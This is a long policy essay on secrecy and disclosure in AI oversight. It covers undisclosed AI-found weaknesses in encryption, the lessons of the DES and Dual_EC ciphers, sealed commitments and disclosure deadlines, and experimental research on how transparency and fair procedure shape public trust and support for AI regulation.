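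Even brief secrecy about harmless findings can do harm. Anthropic showed its post-quantum results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it "shameful" that those involved had kept the secret for weeks and, in his view, caused unnecessary panic. Two weeks seems a reasonable time to check whether a result is dangerous, but the leaks show how quickly people speculate when they lack information.

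### How much a reassurance is worth

The NSA's warning of a "significant threat" is consistent with the joint statement's denial of an "immediate and widespread threat." The warning included quantum computers and covered future threats, while the joint statement covered only AI and the present. The denial also doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one in two years. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Hospital records that must stay private for decades are therefore at risk today, even if nobody can read them until 2030.

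The threat is serious if attackers could exploit the weaknesses before most users have upgraded. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of that at 20% before any official speaks. If the threat is not serious, officials will almost certainly reassure the public, say with 95% probability. If it is serious, they may still do so, say with 90% probability, to prevent panic or to avoid telling foreign spies where to look.

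In 1,000 such situations, 200 would be serious, and officials would reassure the public in 180 of those and in 760 of the other 800. Of these 940 reassurances, 180 would hide a serious threat, or about 19%. The outsider's initial estimate was 20%, so they learn almost nothing from a reassurance.

An independent panel examining the same evidence would reassure people with probability 0.95 if the threat were not serious, and 0.20 if it were, because it might still make a mistake. In 1,000 cases, 200 of them serious, the panel would give 760 true reassurances and 40 false ones. Its reassurance would therefore lower the chance of a serious threat from 20% to 5% (40 in 800).

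| Who speaks | Chance of reassuring if the threat is serious | Chance of reassuring if it is not | Chance of a serious threat after a reassurance | Chance of a serious threat if none comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 0.90 | 0.95 | 19% | 33% |
| Officials who fear being found out | 0.60 | 0.95 | 14% | 67% |
| Independent panel | 0.20 | 0.95 | 5% | 80% |

When the officials in the top row reassure people, they are right 81% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who always says "don't worry" without looking at the evidence. A reassurance is informative only if the speaker would probably have withheld it in a bad case.

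Nobody knows the true probabilities, and 0.90 may be too high. Officials' careers can end when false reassurance is exposed, and the middle row shows that fear of this makes their statements stronger evidence. In December, the NSA announced a significant threat as well as reassuring people. An agency that cared only about keeping people calm would not have announced the threat, so the warning deserves more weight than the denial.

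The companies' statement of 5 December adds little to the government's because the two were not independent. The companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose, and the officials had consulted them on the assessment. Anthropic had also recently sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, and alarming news could have hurt their price. The companies' plans are better evidence. Both are bringing forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The expense would make little sense if they thought the weaknesses trivial, but a company that expected attacks next week would move faster.

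### The DES cipher

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so outsiders have long wondered which aim its advice serves. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, wanted a cipher for banks and government offices. IBM designed one, the NSA advised on it, and the bureau published it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

The cipher scrambled data with tables that differed from those in IBM's earlier design, and neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain them. Critics suspected that the tables hid a weakness only the NSA could use. They also objected that the key was only 56 bits long. That allows about 72 quadrillion keys (2⁵⁶), few enough for a rich attacker to try them all.

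The critics were wrong about the tables. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed that the designers had known of the method since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA they kept quiet, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The AI companies say they are now protecting dangerous discoveries in much the same way.

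But the short key was a real weakness. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted an even shorter key of 48 bits, which would have made the search 256 times faster.

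In 1977, outsiders could calculate the effect of the short key because its length was public, but they had no comparable way to judge the tables. The agency had helped to strengthen the tables but refused to explain them, and it would have refused in the same way if it had weakened them.

### The Dual_EC generator

Software creates encryption keys with a random-number generator, and anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted. Dual_EC depended on constants whose origin the standard did not explain.

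In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. They did not accuse anyone of doing so. Dual_EC was also far slower than the alternatives, so there was little honest reason to prefer it.

In September 2013 The New York Times reported that internal NSA memos, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. NIST quickly advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had meant to weaken its products.

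For six years, outsiders knew that a back door was possible but not whether the NSA held the key to it. That was reason enough for a careful engineer to choose another generator, but it did not prove that the agency had done anything wrong. Many users who relied on official approval never heard the objection.

Both cases involved unexplained numbers and the NSA, and they looked much the same, though the agency had helped to protect users in one and betrayed them in the other. We cannot estimate from two cases how often it does either, but they support the calculation's central assumption that official assurances may sound alike whether the truth is good or bad. Outsiders did best when they had something to examine, such as a key's length or a generator's structure.

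Although the weaknesses were secret in December 2026, anyone could examine the remedy. The post-quantum standards are public, and cryptographers around the world have spent years trying to break them. Two days before the NSA's warning, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) had recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. A bank can therefore follow the NSA's advice without having to trust the agency.

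### What could stand in for publication

Outside reviewers with security clearance could read the secret findings and publish a judgement without revealing the details. In an early example, the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the DES dispute in 1978 with access to classified material and published a short summary. The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Critics had an answer about the tables 12 years before Biham and Shamir's work supported it. The committee was less useful on the key length, which it said IBM considered more than adequate.

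CIRG, whose 21 members are mostly academics serving in a personal capacity, is an obvious candidate for such work today. In its assessment of Anthropic's published results, the group was calm about the present but warned that the new attack would probably improve, so it seems willing to deliver unwelcome news. It has not published a judgement on the secret weaknesses. Some members have commercial ties to IBM, Duality Technologies or cryptocurrency firms.

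If the government granted clearances to such a group, it could also refuse them to its critics. Reviewers would need the right to choose their own colleagues and to say publicly that they disagreed with the official assessment, even if they could not reveal why. Without these rights, their approval would give the public little more reason for trust than the agency's own.

Reviewers should also see failed attacks. CIRG asks developers to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Its member Chris Peikert made a similar request in November, according to The Block. If a model spends a month attacking a cipher and fails, reporting this gives users some grounds for confidence and generally helps an attacker much less than revealing a successful method would.

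A sealed commitment lets people check later what someone knew at a certain time. A company writes down its finding and runs the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. At first it publishes only the fingerprint. When it publishes the document years later, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the text has not changed.

This can go wrong if the text is guessable. On 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted the fingerprint of the title of Anthropic's unpublished paper, and by 7:10 the next morning someone had recovered the title. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but people can fingerprint one guess after another until they find a match. Adding a long random string to the text before fingerprinting it, and keeping the string secret until the text is revealed, makes guessing impractical.

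If the companies and the NSA had sealed their assessments in the summer, the public could one day have learned who knew what and when. They can still seal their current ones, including a forecast of how soon attackers could use the weaknesses. But sealing a document does not prove that it is true. A dishonest agency could seal ten conflicting forecasts and open only the one that proved right, or never open any. A public register of every sealed document would prevent the agency from hiding its wrong forecasts, and leaving a copy of each document with a court would make it harder to keep them all secret.

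Fixed disclosure dates would prevent indefinite delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption takes much longer to fix because millions of systems have to change. American and British officials aim to complete the upgrade to post-quantum encryption by the start of 2031, so it would be reckless to publish methods for exploiting such a weakness after only 90 days.

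Different facts can have different disclosure deadlines. Officials could disclose the existence of a serious weakness within weeks, and the history of who knew about it within a year or two. The exact dates in that history might show a rival how quickly the companies' models are improving, but this will matter less as the models age. An independent reviewer, such as a judge, should have to approve any extension. DES had no disclosure deadline, and Coppersmith gave his explanation 20 years after the designers learned of the attack, when others had already published the attack themselves.

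The attack methods may have to stay secret even after everyone has upgraded their encryption. New encryption does not protect messages that a foreign intelligence service copied years earlier, and publishing the attack would help that service read them. A fixed date for publishing the methods should therefore depend on how long the stolen information remains sensitive, which for medical records could be a patient's lifetime.

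## Whether openness makes people trust an institution more

Experiments, mostly on governments and regulators, have found that openness increases trust only some of the time. Campaigners often promise that disclosure will increase trust in AI companies and agencies, but the main reason for publishing is to let someone check an institution's work. If the work is poor, publication should make people trust the institution less.

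### Openness about what, and to whom

Suppose a developer finds that its new model sometimes helps users break into computers, and it delays the release by a month. It can publish the test results. It can also explain why the scores were too bad for a release and what it will do about them, which is openness about reasons. Or it can publish the minutes of the meeting where managers argued about the delay, which is one form of openness about process. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) distinguishes openness about process from openness about reasons, following the political theorist Jane Mansbridge.

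The developer can also choose whether to publish for everyone or let a few outside experts see nearly everything and tell the public what they concluded. OpenAI took the second approach when it let METR's staff into its offices. Experts can see material that would be dangerous to publish, but everyone else has to trust the experts.

### Experiments on open decisions

Some of the best-known experiments come from a group around the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht. Participants read about a school that was adopting new rules of conduct. Some read the reasons for the rules, while others were shown the deliberations. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept the procedure if they learned the reasoning behind the decision. Careful reasons given after a closed meeting worked about as well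 as full openness, unless the open discussion came close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument.

Few product release meetings are likely to meet that standard. Minutes showing that managers worried about a competitor's launch date might be very informative, but they probably wouldn't reassure anyone.

*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment on regulators, which are closer to an AI oversight body than a school is. The researchers assigned each of 1,546 Dutch adults to read about the national regulator for education, health care or financial markets. A control group read only a general description of the agency. Everyone else also read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and imposed a penalty a year later. Some of them also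 learned about the hearings before the penalty, some the reason for it (protecting vulnerable pupils, patients or customers), some both and some neither.

People who read about the decisions trusted the agency more. The information explained about 2% of the variation in trust (a partial eta squared of 0.020). If the five groups were about equal in size, average trust was roughly a third of a standard deviation higher in the informed groups than in the control group. A randomly chosen informed person would then be more trusting than a randomly chosen uninformed person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the information had no effect.

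Adding reasons made no difference overall. It helped only with the education regulator, whose decision respondents considered the most difficult, perhaps because a heavy fine on a school also hurts its pupils. Explanations may help most when people can see that a decision has a downside.

The increase in trust was not statistically significant for the financial regulator. Only 28% of respondents had a good idea of what this agency does, compared with more than half for each of the other two. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that a few facts may not make people feel much closer to an agency whose field is so abstract and technical. Testing frontier models is at least as abstract, so the result for an AI regulator would probably be more like the financial regulator's.

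The experiment also presented the regulators favorably. The agencies had caught the offender and eventually punished it, and respondents generally approved of the punishment more than of the second chance. No respondent read about an inspector who had missed a danger for years. The results therefore show that people trust a regulator somewhat more after learning that it did its job, but they provide little evidence about the effect of openness itself. Three of the six authors worked at the agencies they were studying, which helped make the scenarios realistic but also gave them a stake in the results.

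### When the news is bad

Openness had less favorable effects on trust in an earlier set of experiments on 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. In *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) showed students government web pages about air pollution in the Netherlands or identity theft in South Korea. One experiment gave full information about how officials had reached a decision, another gave a balanced account of a policy's good and bad sides, and another reported good or bad results. The control groups saw no website. The students then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

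| What students saw | Effect on perceived competence, South Korea | Effect on perceived competence, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Full account of the decision process | Down 0.93 points | No significant effect |
| Balanced account of the policy | Down 0.4 points | No significant effect |
| Bad results | Down 1.06 points | Lower than after good results, but not significantly lower than in the control group |

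A fall of a full point on a five-point scale is very large. Good results did not raise perceived competence in South Korea, so the government had more to lose than to gain. The students did not rate either government as significantly more honest after it published its failures, perhaps because they took publication for granted and noticed only the failure.

The researchers attribute the difference between the countries to culture. South Koreans, they argue, are more accepting of hierarchy and expect more of their government, so evidence of its limits shocks them more. They add that the Dutch have had longer to get used to open government and critical news. A comparison of two countries cannot settle this, especially when the topic and the level of government also differed. Some of the Korean comparisons involved only around 50 students, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the result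 is a good reason to doubt that openness always builds trust.

Grimmelikhuijsen's doctoral thesis, *Transparency and trust*, calls openness a "hygiene factor". Openness did not raise trust in his experiments, but people could lose trust if they were disappointed with how open the government was.

The right to request documents does not seem to reassure people much either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) made people aware of their rights under the American freedom of information law, which Protect Democracy used to request the AI-testing framework. This awareness had either no relation to trust in agencies or a slightly negative one. Learning about the right may remind people that officials have things to hide.

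In an experiment with 1,032 participants, de Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, found that openness also works less well when officials have to trade human life or well-being against other goods. Many people find such trade-offs offensive however good the reasoning is. An AI developer that explained what chance of mass deaths it considers acceptable would face this problem.

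The broader literature is also mixed. In 2017, Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen reviewed 187 studies of government transparency and found stronger evidence that it reduces corruption and improves financial management than that it creates trust. Those benefits do not depend on reassuring the public, because an official who expects an audit has a reason to keep honest accounts even if no ordinary citizen reads them.

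### Experts who vouch for an institution

Most people will never read a developer's test results, so they have to judge its openness by other means. *Transparency actually* (De Fine Licht, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,099 people. Those who believed that a political decision was transparent considered the procedure fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome. But this belief depended largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and less on how open the procedure actually was. Actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance.

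This is encouraging for openness that works through experts. If citizens respond to what a credible outsider tells them about a process, a developer can gain trust by showing dangerous material to a few examiners, without publishing it or expecting citizens to read 200 pages.

If a favourable statement increases trust whether or not the process is open, as this finding suggests, a company can pay for the statement, keep the process closed, and gain trust it may not deserve. A developer that lets examiners in but can veto their report gives the public a cue to trust it but little evidence that it deserves trust.

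### Why secrecy can impress people

People sometimes value information more when it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd, psychologists at the University of Colorado, ran three experiments on how Americans judge information about foreign policy. In the first, described in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, participants read policy papers from the State Department and the National Security Council and rated a paper's quality higher when the researchers presented it as secret.

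People use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that leads them to infer quality from secrecy. Van Boven and Judd explained in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people considered national security decisions wiser when officials had based them on information labelled secret, even though the information was identical.

Treating secrecy as a sign of quality can be reasonable. The blog Sources and Methods (2013) relays the researchers' point that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. A diplomat's private cable, for example, may well be franker than the embassy's press release. People make a mistake when they rate the same content more highly because it is labelled secret.

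If the shortcut extends to AI, people would believe a classified NSA assessment of a model more readily than an identical one that CAISI had published. Officials would then have an incentive to classify a weak assessment, since secrecy would hide its faults and make it more credible. But the experiments were about foreign policy, and people may be less impressed by secrets about a product they use every day.

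A government can also benefit when its officials speak anonymously. In two American survey experiments, *Unnamed but Reassuring* found that messages from anonymous officials could raise support for covert action more than messages from named ones, apparently because people took the anonymous messages as a sign that the operation would succeed.

This doesn't mean that people like secrecy. In three experiments for *Why So Secretive?* (2020), the political scientist Rachel Myrick asked 3,000 American adults about imaginary crises abroad, such as a revolt against a dictator. The US government intervened and either informed the public or kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval on a seven-point scale before and after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

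In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points before people knew the outcome and by less than 0.2 points afterwards. Success raised approval by 1.2 points. Across all three experiments, success mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy. People might have focused on the outcome because they heard about it last, so Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people who read everything before giving a single rating. Secrecy had an even smaller effect on their ratings.

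Americans objected more when secrecy served no purpose. When military experts agreed that keeping the operation secret would not affect its outcome, secrecy lowered Americans' ratings by 0.9 points before the outcome was known and by about half a point afterwards. Myrick's *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023), a later experiment on diplomacy, found a similar pattern. People generally disliked secret talks, but they minded them less when the government was protecting sensitive information or improving the chance of an agreement, and more when it wanted to avoid criticism at home. In Germany, too, *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* found that secret negotiations reduced support for a policy whatever its content.

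These results conflict less than they seem to, because Travers and his colleagues asked how good a piece of information was, while Myrick asked whether people approved of what the government had done. Someone can assume that the NSA's secret findings are accurate and still resent not being told them. Myrick's work also suggests that Americans would tolerate secret test questions more readily than a secret framework, because the White House gave no security reason in August for withholding the framework.

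Myrick told her participants whether the military operation had succeeded, but the public cannot tell whether an AI safety agency has. If there is no attack, the agency may have prevented one, or there may never have been going to be one. The public therefore mostly cannot see the good outcomes that make people forgive secrecy. If a disaster happened, people would see it and would probably judge the secrecy that preceded it harshly.

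### Telling people about the risks of AI

Experiments on AI itself often measure trust in different things. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that "trust" could mean anything from confidence in a system's reliability to trust in institutions or developers. Only about 12% of the studies used survey experiments. An experiment might show that a medical program seems more trustworthy when it explains its diagnoses, but this would not tell us whether patients trust the company more when it publishes its failed tests.

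Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured trust in the British government. They analysed answers from 1,198 people who each read about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each case described either human officials doing the work or an AI system doing it faster and more cheaply. Some versions added a hidden risk: that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

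When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but they felt less in control by about a third of a point. When they also read about any of the risks, trust fell below its level for human officials. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and roughly two-thirds of people wanted the government to use less AI.

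Wuttke and colleagues recommend that policymakers openly explain how they are dealing with the risks, even though a government that wanted only to be trusted would advertise the benefits and keep quiet about the risks. Their experiment does not show that such explanations would restore trust, because no version of the text described a solution. It does suggest that trust is fragile when it depends on people not knowing about a problem, since it can disappear when a journalist tells them.

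The version about opaque decisions is the most relevant to corporate secrecy. In the tax example, the manufacturer refused to reveal the system's data and rules, supposedly to protect trade secrets, and critics warned that the AI might favour wealthy taxpayers. People could have reacted to the secrecy, the possible unfairness or both. A better test would keep the accusation of bias the same and vary only whether the manufacturer let an independent expert examine the system.

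### O'Neill's case against disclosure for its own sake

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, a well-known critic of transparency, set out her argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002. The argument has several steps, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

She begins by arguing that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. This seems right. Patients would distrust a doctor who lied to them about a diagnosis, but not one who kept other people's secrets. But deception and secrecy are harder to separate with AI developers, because an outsider often cannot rule out deception without seeing what is secret.

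Publishing information does not prevent deception. A company can hide a bad result among a hundred good ones, or publish a misleading score that outsiders cannot check.

O'Neill also argues that information helps people place their trust well only if they can sort and assess it. For AI, this is the most persuasive part of her case. A citizen who opens a long model card and reads that the model scored 67% on an unfamiliar test has learned almost nothing about whether it is safe.

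Finally, she warns that people who expect to be quoted become less candid. An engineer who knows her emails will be published may stop writing down her doubts, and then even her managers will not learn of them. The danger is real for emails and meeting minutes but smaller for test results, particularly if a rule sets in advance which tests a developer must run and report.

O'Neill concludes that more disclosure can leave people more confused and more suspicious. The experiments partly support this, since openness sometimes lowered trust. But the researchers mostly used short, simple texts, so they did not really test what happens when people have too much to read. The students in South Korea may simply have understood that the government was doing badly.

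A strong reply is that secrecy prevents everyone, including experts, from assessing an institution. Few people could have found the weakness in the Dual_EC random-number generator, but two researchers did because the design was public. If NIST had kept the design secret on the grounds that ordinary people would not understand it, the researchers could not have warned anyone.

The reply shows that O'Neill's argument cannot justify secrecy. She did not intend it to, and wants information that people can assess. But the reply does not fully answer her, because the public still has to decide which experts to believe. If one specialist calls a model dangerous and another, paid by the developer, calls it safe, a citizen who cannot follow the technical dispute is not much better off. The public can more easily judge simpler things, such as who pays each expert and whether either has ever published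 a finding that their funder disliked.

### A 200-page report with a serious failure

Suppose a company publishes a 200-page safety report on a new model. A table on page 140 shows that the safeguard against helping people attack hospital computers failed in 30 of 100 attempts. The company says it has since fixed the problem, and it releases the model. The accounts of openness predict quite different outcomes.

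| Account | Public trust in the company | Whether trust becomes better placed |
|---|---|---|
| Openness builds trust | Rises, whatever the report contains | Not reliably, since a report from a reckless company would have the same effect |
| Reasons matter (de Fine Licht and colleagues) | Holds up if the company explains convincingly why the fix is good enough | Yes, if someone can check the explanation |
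| Bad results matter (the Dutch and Korean students) | Falls on competence, with no gain for honesty | Partly, since people notice the failure but ignore the candour |
| Outside cues matter (de Fine Licht) | Follows what experts and journalists tell people about the report | Only as far as the experts are competent and free to criticise |
| Secrecy suggests quality (*The Secrecy Heuristic*) | Recovers if officials say that secret tests found the model safe | No, because the secret label adds no evidence |
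| People cannot assess the report (O'Neill) | Falls, as people become confused and suspicious | No, until someone makes the evidence usable |

The third and fourth rows seem the most likely combination. Few people would read as far as page 140, but a journalist would. Most people would then learn of the failure from a headline, and trust would probably fall.

Whether trust should fall when a company publishes a failure depends partly on whether the company had a choice about publishing it. Suppose tests reveal a serious failure at 30 of 100 careful companies and 60 of 100 careless ones. Disclosure is voluntary, and the careful companies publish 27 of their failures while the careless ones publish 12. Of the 39 companies that report a failure, 27 are careful, or 69%. Of the 161 that report none, 73 are careful, or 45%. In this example, a company that publishes a failure is more likely to be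 careful than one that reports none.

If a law forces every company to publish its failures, and the companies obey, 90 reports show a failure. Only 30 of those reports (33%) come from careful companies, whereas 64% of the companies with clean reports are careful. In this case, a reported failure is evidence that a company isn't careful.

These numbers are invented, and the first result depends on careful companies being much more candid than careless ones. But if the public reacts as the students did, it will treat every published failure as bad news, even when the company could have hidden it. Careful companies will then lose trust by being honest and may stop volunteering their failures. A disclosure law would remove the temptation to hide failures, and it would also make the public roughly right to treat each published failure as bad news.

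## What makes people accept an oversight body

An oversight body that can delay or block a model will sometimes disappoint developers who have to wait, customers who wanted the product, or citizens who think it allowed something dangerous. People who accept a decision they dislike usually do so because they think the body had the right to make it.

### The right to decide

An oversight body has perceived legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions believe it has the right to make them, even if they dislike the decisions themselves. Normative legitimacy means that the body actually has that right by moral or democratic standards. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy.

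Suppose Congress creates an AI safety board by law, with public hearings and a right of appeal to the courts. The board blocks a popular model, and a false rumour spreads that a competitor bribed the board's members. Few people now believe that the board has the right to make such decisions, although by most democratic standards it still does.

People can also accept an oversight body that lacks legitimate authority. For example, a developer might appoint a council of famous scientists, whom it can dismiss at any time, to decide how much risk its models may impose on everyone. The public might accept the council's verdicts because it admires the members, even though nobody outside the company gave the council authority over other people's safety.

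Legitimacy also differs from trust. A woman may trust her brother, an excellent doctor, more than anyone else, but that doesn't give him the right to order her into hospital. A man who loses a lawsuit may think the judge is a fool and still accept that she had the right to decide the case.

### Who has a say, how a body decides and how well it does

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways of justifying a government's power. Input legitimacy comes from giving people a say, so that decisions respond to what they want. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems people share. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. It depends on whether officials work effectively and openly, answer for what they do, and consult the people their decisions affect.

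For an AI safety agency, good input might mean that elected politicians choose its head and that citizens can comment on its rules. Good throughput would mean giving every company the same tests, explaining decisions and hearing appeals. Good output would mean stopping dangerous models without delaying harmless ones.

Some institutions can justify themselves by their results more easily than others. Voters have little say in what a central bank does, but everyone can see whether prices are rising, so the bank can rely largely on its results. An AI safety agency would find this harder because the public mostly cannot see its successes. Its acceptance would therefore depend more on who has a say and how it decides, and secrecy makes its decision process hard for outsiders to judge.

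Schmidt also argued that good procedures ("throughput") seldom earn an institution much credit, but corrupt or biased ones discredit it regardless of its results. This resembles Grimmelikhuijsen's view of openness as a "hygiene factor", which people notice mainly when it is missing. Scharpf and Schmidt were mainly asking what justifies the European Union's power. Whether the same things make ordinary people accept an institution is a separate question that needs evidence.

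### Fair procedure and unwelcome decisions

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). His team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Many had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to keep seeing the authorities as legitimate, even when the outcome went against them. Belief in the law's legitimacy was also a better predictor of whether people said they obeyed it than fear of getting caught.

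In this and later research, people tended to judge a procedure fair if they could tell their side, the official seemed neutral and sincere, and everyone treated them with respect. When an agency delays a model for two months, the developer will probably take it better if the agency explains which test the model failed, listens to the developer's reply and holds its competitors to the same standard. The process under Executive Order 14409 offers little of this, because its threshold is secret and it allows no appeal.

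Tyler's survey could not prove that fair treatment causes acceptance, because people who already respected the police may have judged the same traffic stop as fairer. His respondents also had first-hand experience, while most citizens will never attend a hearing about an AI model and will learn about it from the news. De Fine Licht's experiments on openness suggest that what journalists and experts report about the procedure will matter more to these citizens than the procedure itself.

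If people accept bad news more readily after a polite hearing, as his finding suggests, an agency can hold polite hearings and ignore everything said in them. People would see it as more legitimate, even though it had no better right to decide than before.

### What people in seven countries prefer

The largest experiment on what kind of AI regulation people want is a conjoint survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between proposals whose features varied at random.

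Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. For example, one proposal might aim to protect people's safety and have technology firms write rules for a single country, while the other might aim to promote innovation and have governments write international rules. The respondent chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. A computer combined the features at random, so safety proposals were on average like innovation proposals in every other respect. If people chose safety proposals more often, the objective must have been the reason.

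People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose rules written by governments about 3 points more often than rules written by companies, and international rules about 3 points more often than national ones.

These figures somewhat understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so it could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time (a gap of 12 ÷ 0.57, or about 21 points). By the same calculation, people chose governments over companies less than 53% of the time. With so many respondents, a split of 53 to 47 is statistically clear, but it shows only a slight preference for government oversight over self-regulation.

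The results varied widely between countries. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose the first option in each heading. An asterisk marks differences too small to be statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
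| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies, and South Africans and Indians had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans were indifferent, perhaps because citizens of the two leading AI powers have more to lose from sharing control. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

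A proposal's aim mattered more to respondents than who wrote it. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that people would choose a national safety proposal written by companies about 53% of the time, and an international innovation proposal written by governments about 47% of the time. But respondents had to take each proposal's aim as given, so they might not support self-regulation in practice, even if companies said they put safety first. Verasight found that many people think the rules companies propose mainly serve the companies.

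Highly educated respondents with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than respondents with none of these advantages, and an 8.6-point stronger preference for governments over companies. Officials and executives mostly come from the more privileged group, so they may misjudge what the public will accept if they consult only one another.

The experiment provides less evidence about who should inspect AI models. In it, governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and a person may want a government to write them but independent specialists to check that companies comply. None of the three settings involved testing a frontier model before release. Answers also varied by setting, with people preferring governments for rules about policing and warfare but having no clear preference between governments and companies for rules about the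 workplace.

### Support for regulation barely depends on trust

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Neither trust in technology companies nor trust in government significantly predicted support for regulation, even though people who trust AI companies might see less need for it and people who distrust the government might be wary of giving it more power.

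Trust may have a small effect on support, but the estimates are precise enough to make a large one unlikely. After adjustment for country, education, perceived risk and other differences, people with high trust in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher on support than people with low trust (95% confidence interval roughly −0.02 to 0.29). The estimate for trust in government was almost the same. By comparison, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

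When Lundgren and Tallberg looked only at whether people agreed at all that AI requires regulation, those with high trust in companies were more likely to agree. Perhaps they regard regulation as a normal part of a well-run industry. This was one of several analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, so the result is only tentative.

People who distrust the companies may see AI as riskier and therefore want more regulation, in which case the adjustment for perceived risk would hide that part of the effect of distrust. But the unadjusted correlations with support for regulation were also tiny, at 0.04 for trust in companies and 0.06 for trust in government. Combining seven countries may still hide stronger relationships within some of them.

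Trust did affect who people wanted to write the rules. Respondents who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly than those who did not. Respondents who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules, but still slightly favored them. Trust in institutions therefore seems to predict which regulator people want better than it predicts whether they want one.

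### The RAND survey

Lundgren and Tallberg let respondents choose only between companies and governments. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) offered more options in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Their employer, the American research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025.

Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 78% gave it at least a 6, and 48% a 10. The question's wording made agreement easy, since few people would object to monitoring "for safety" or want an irresponsible entity to do it.

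Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

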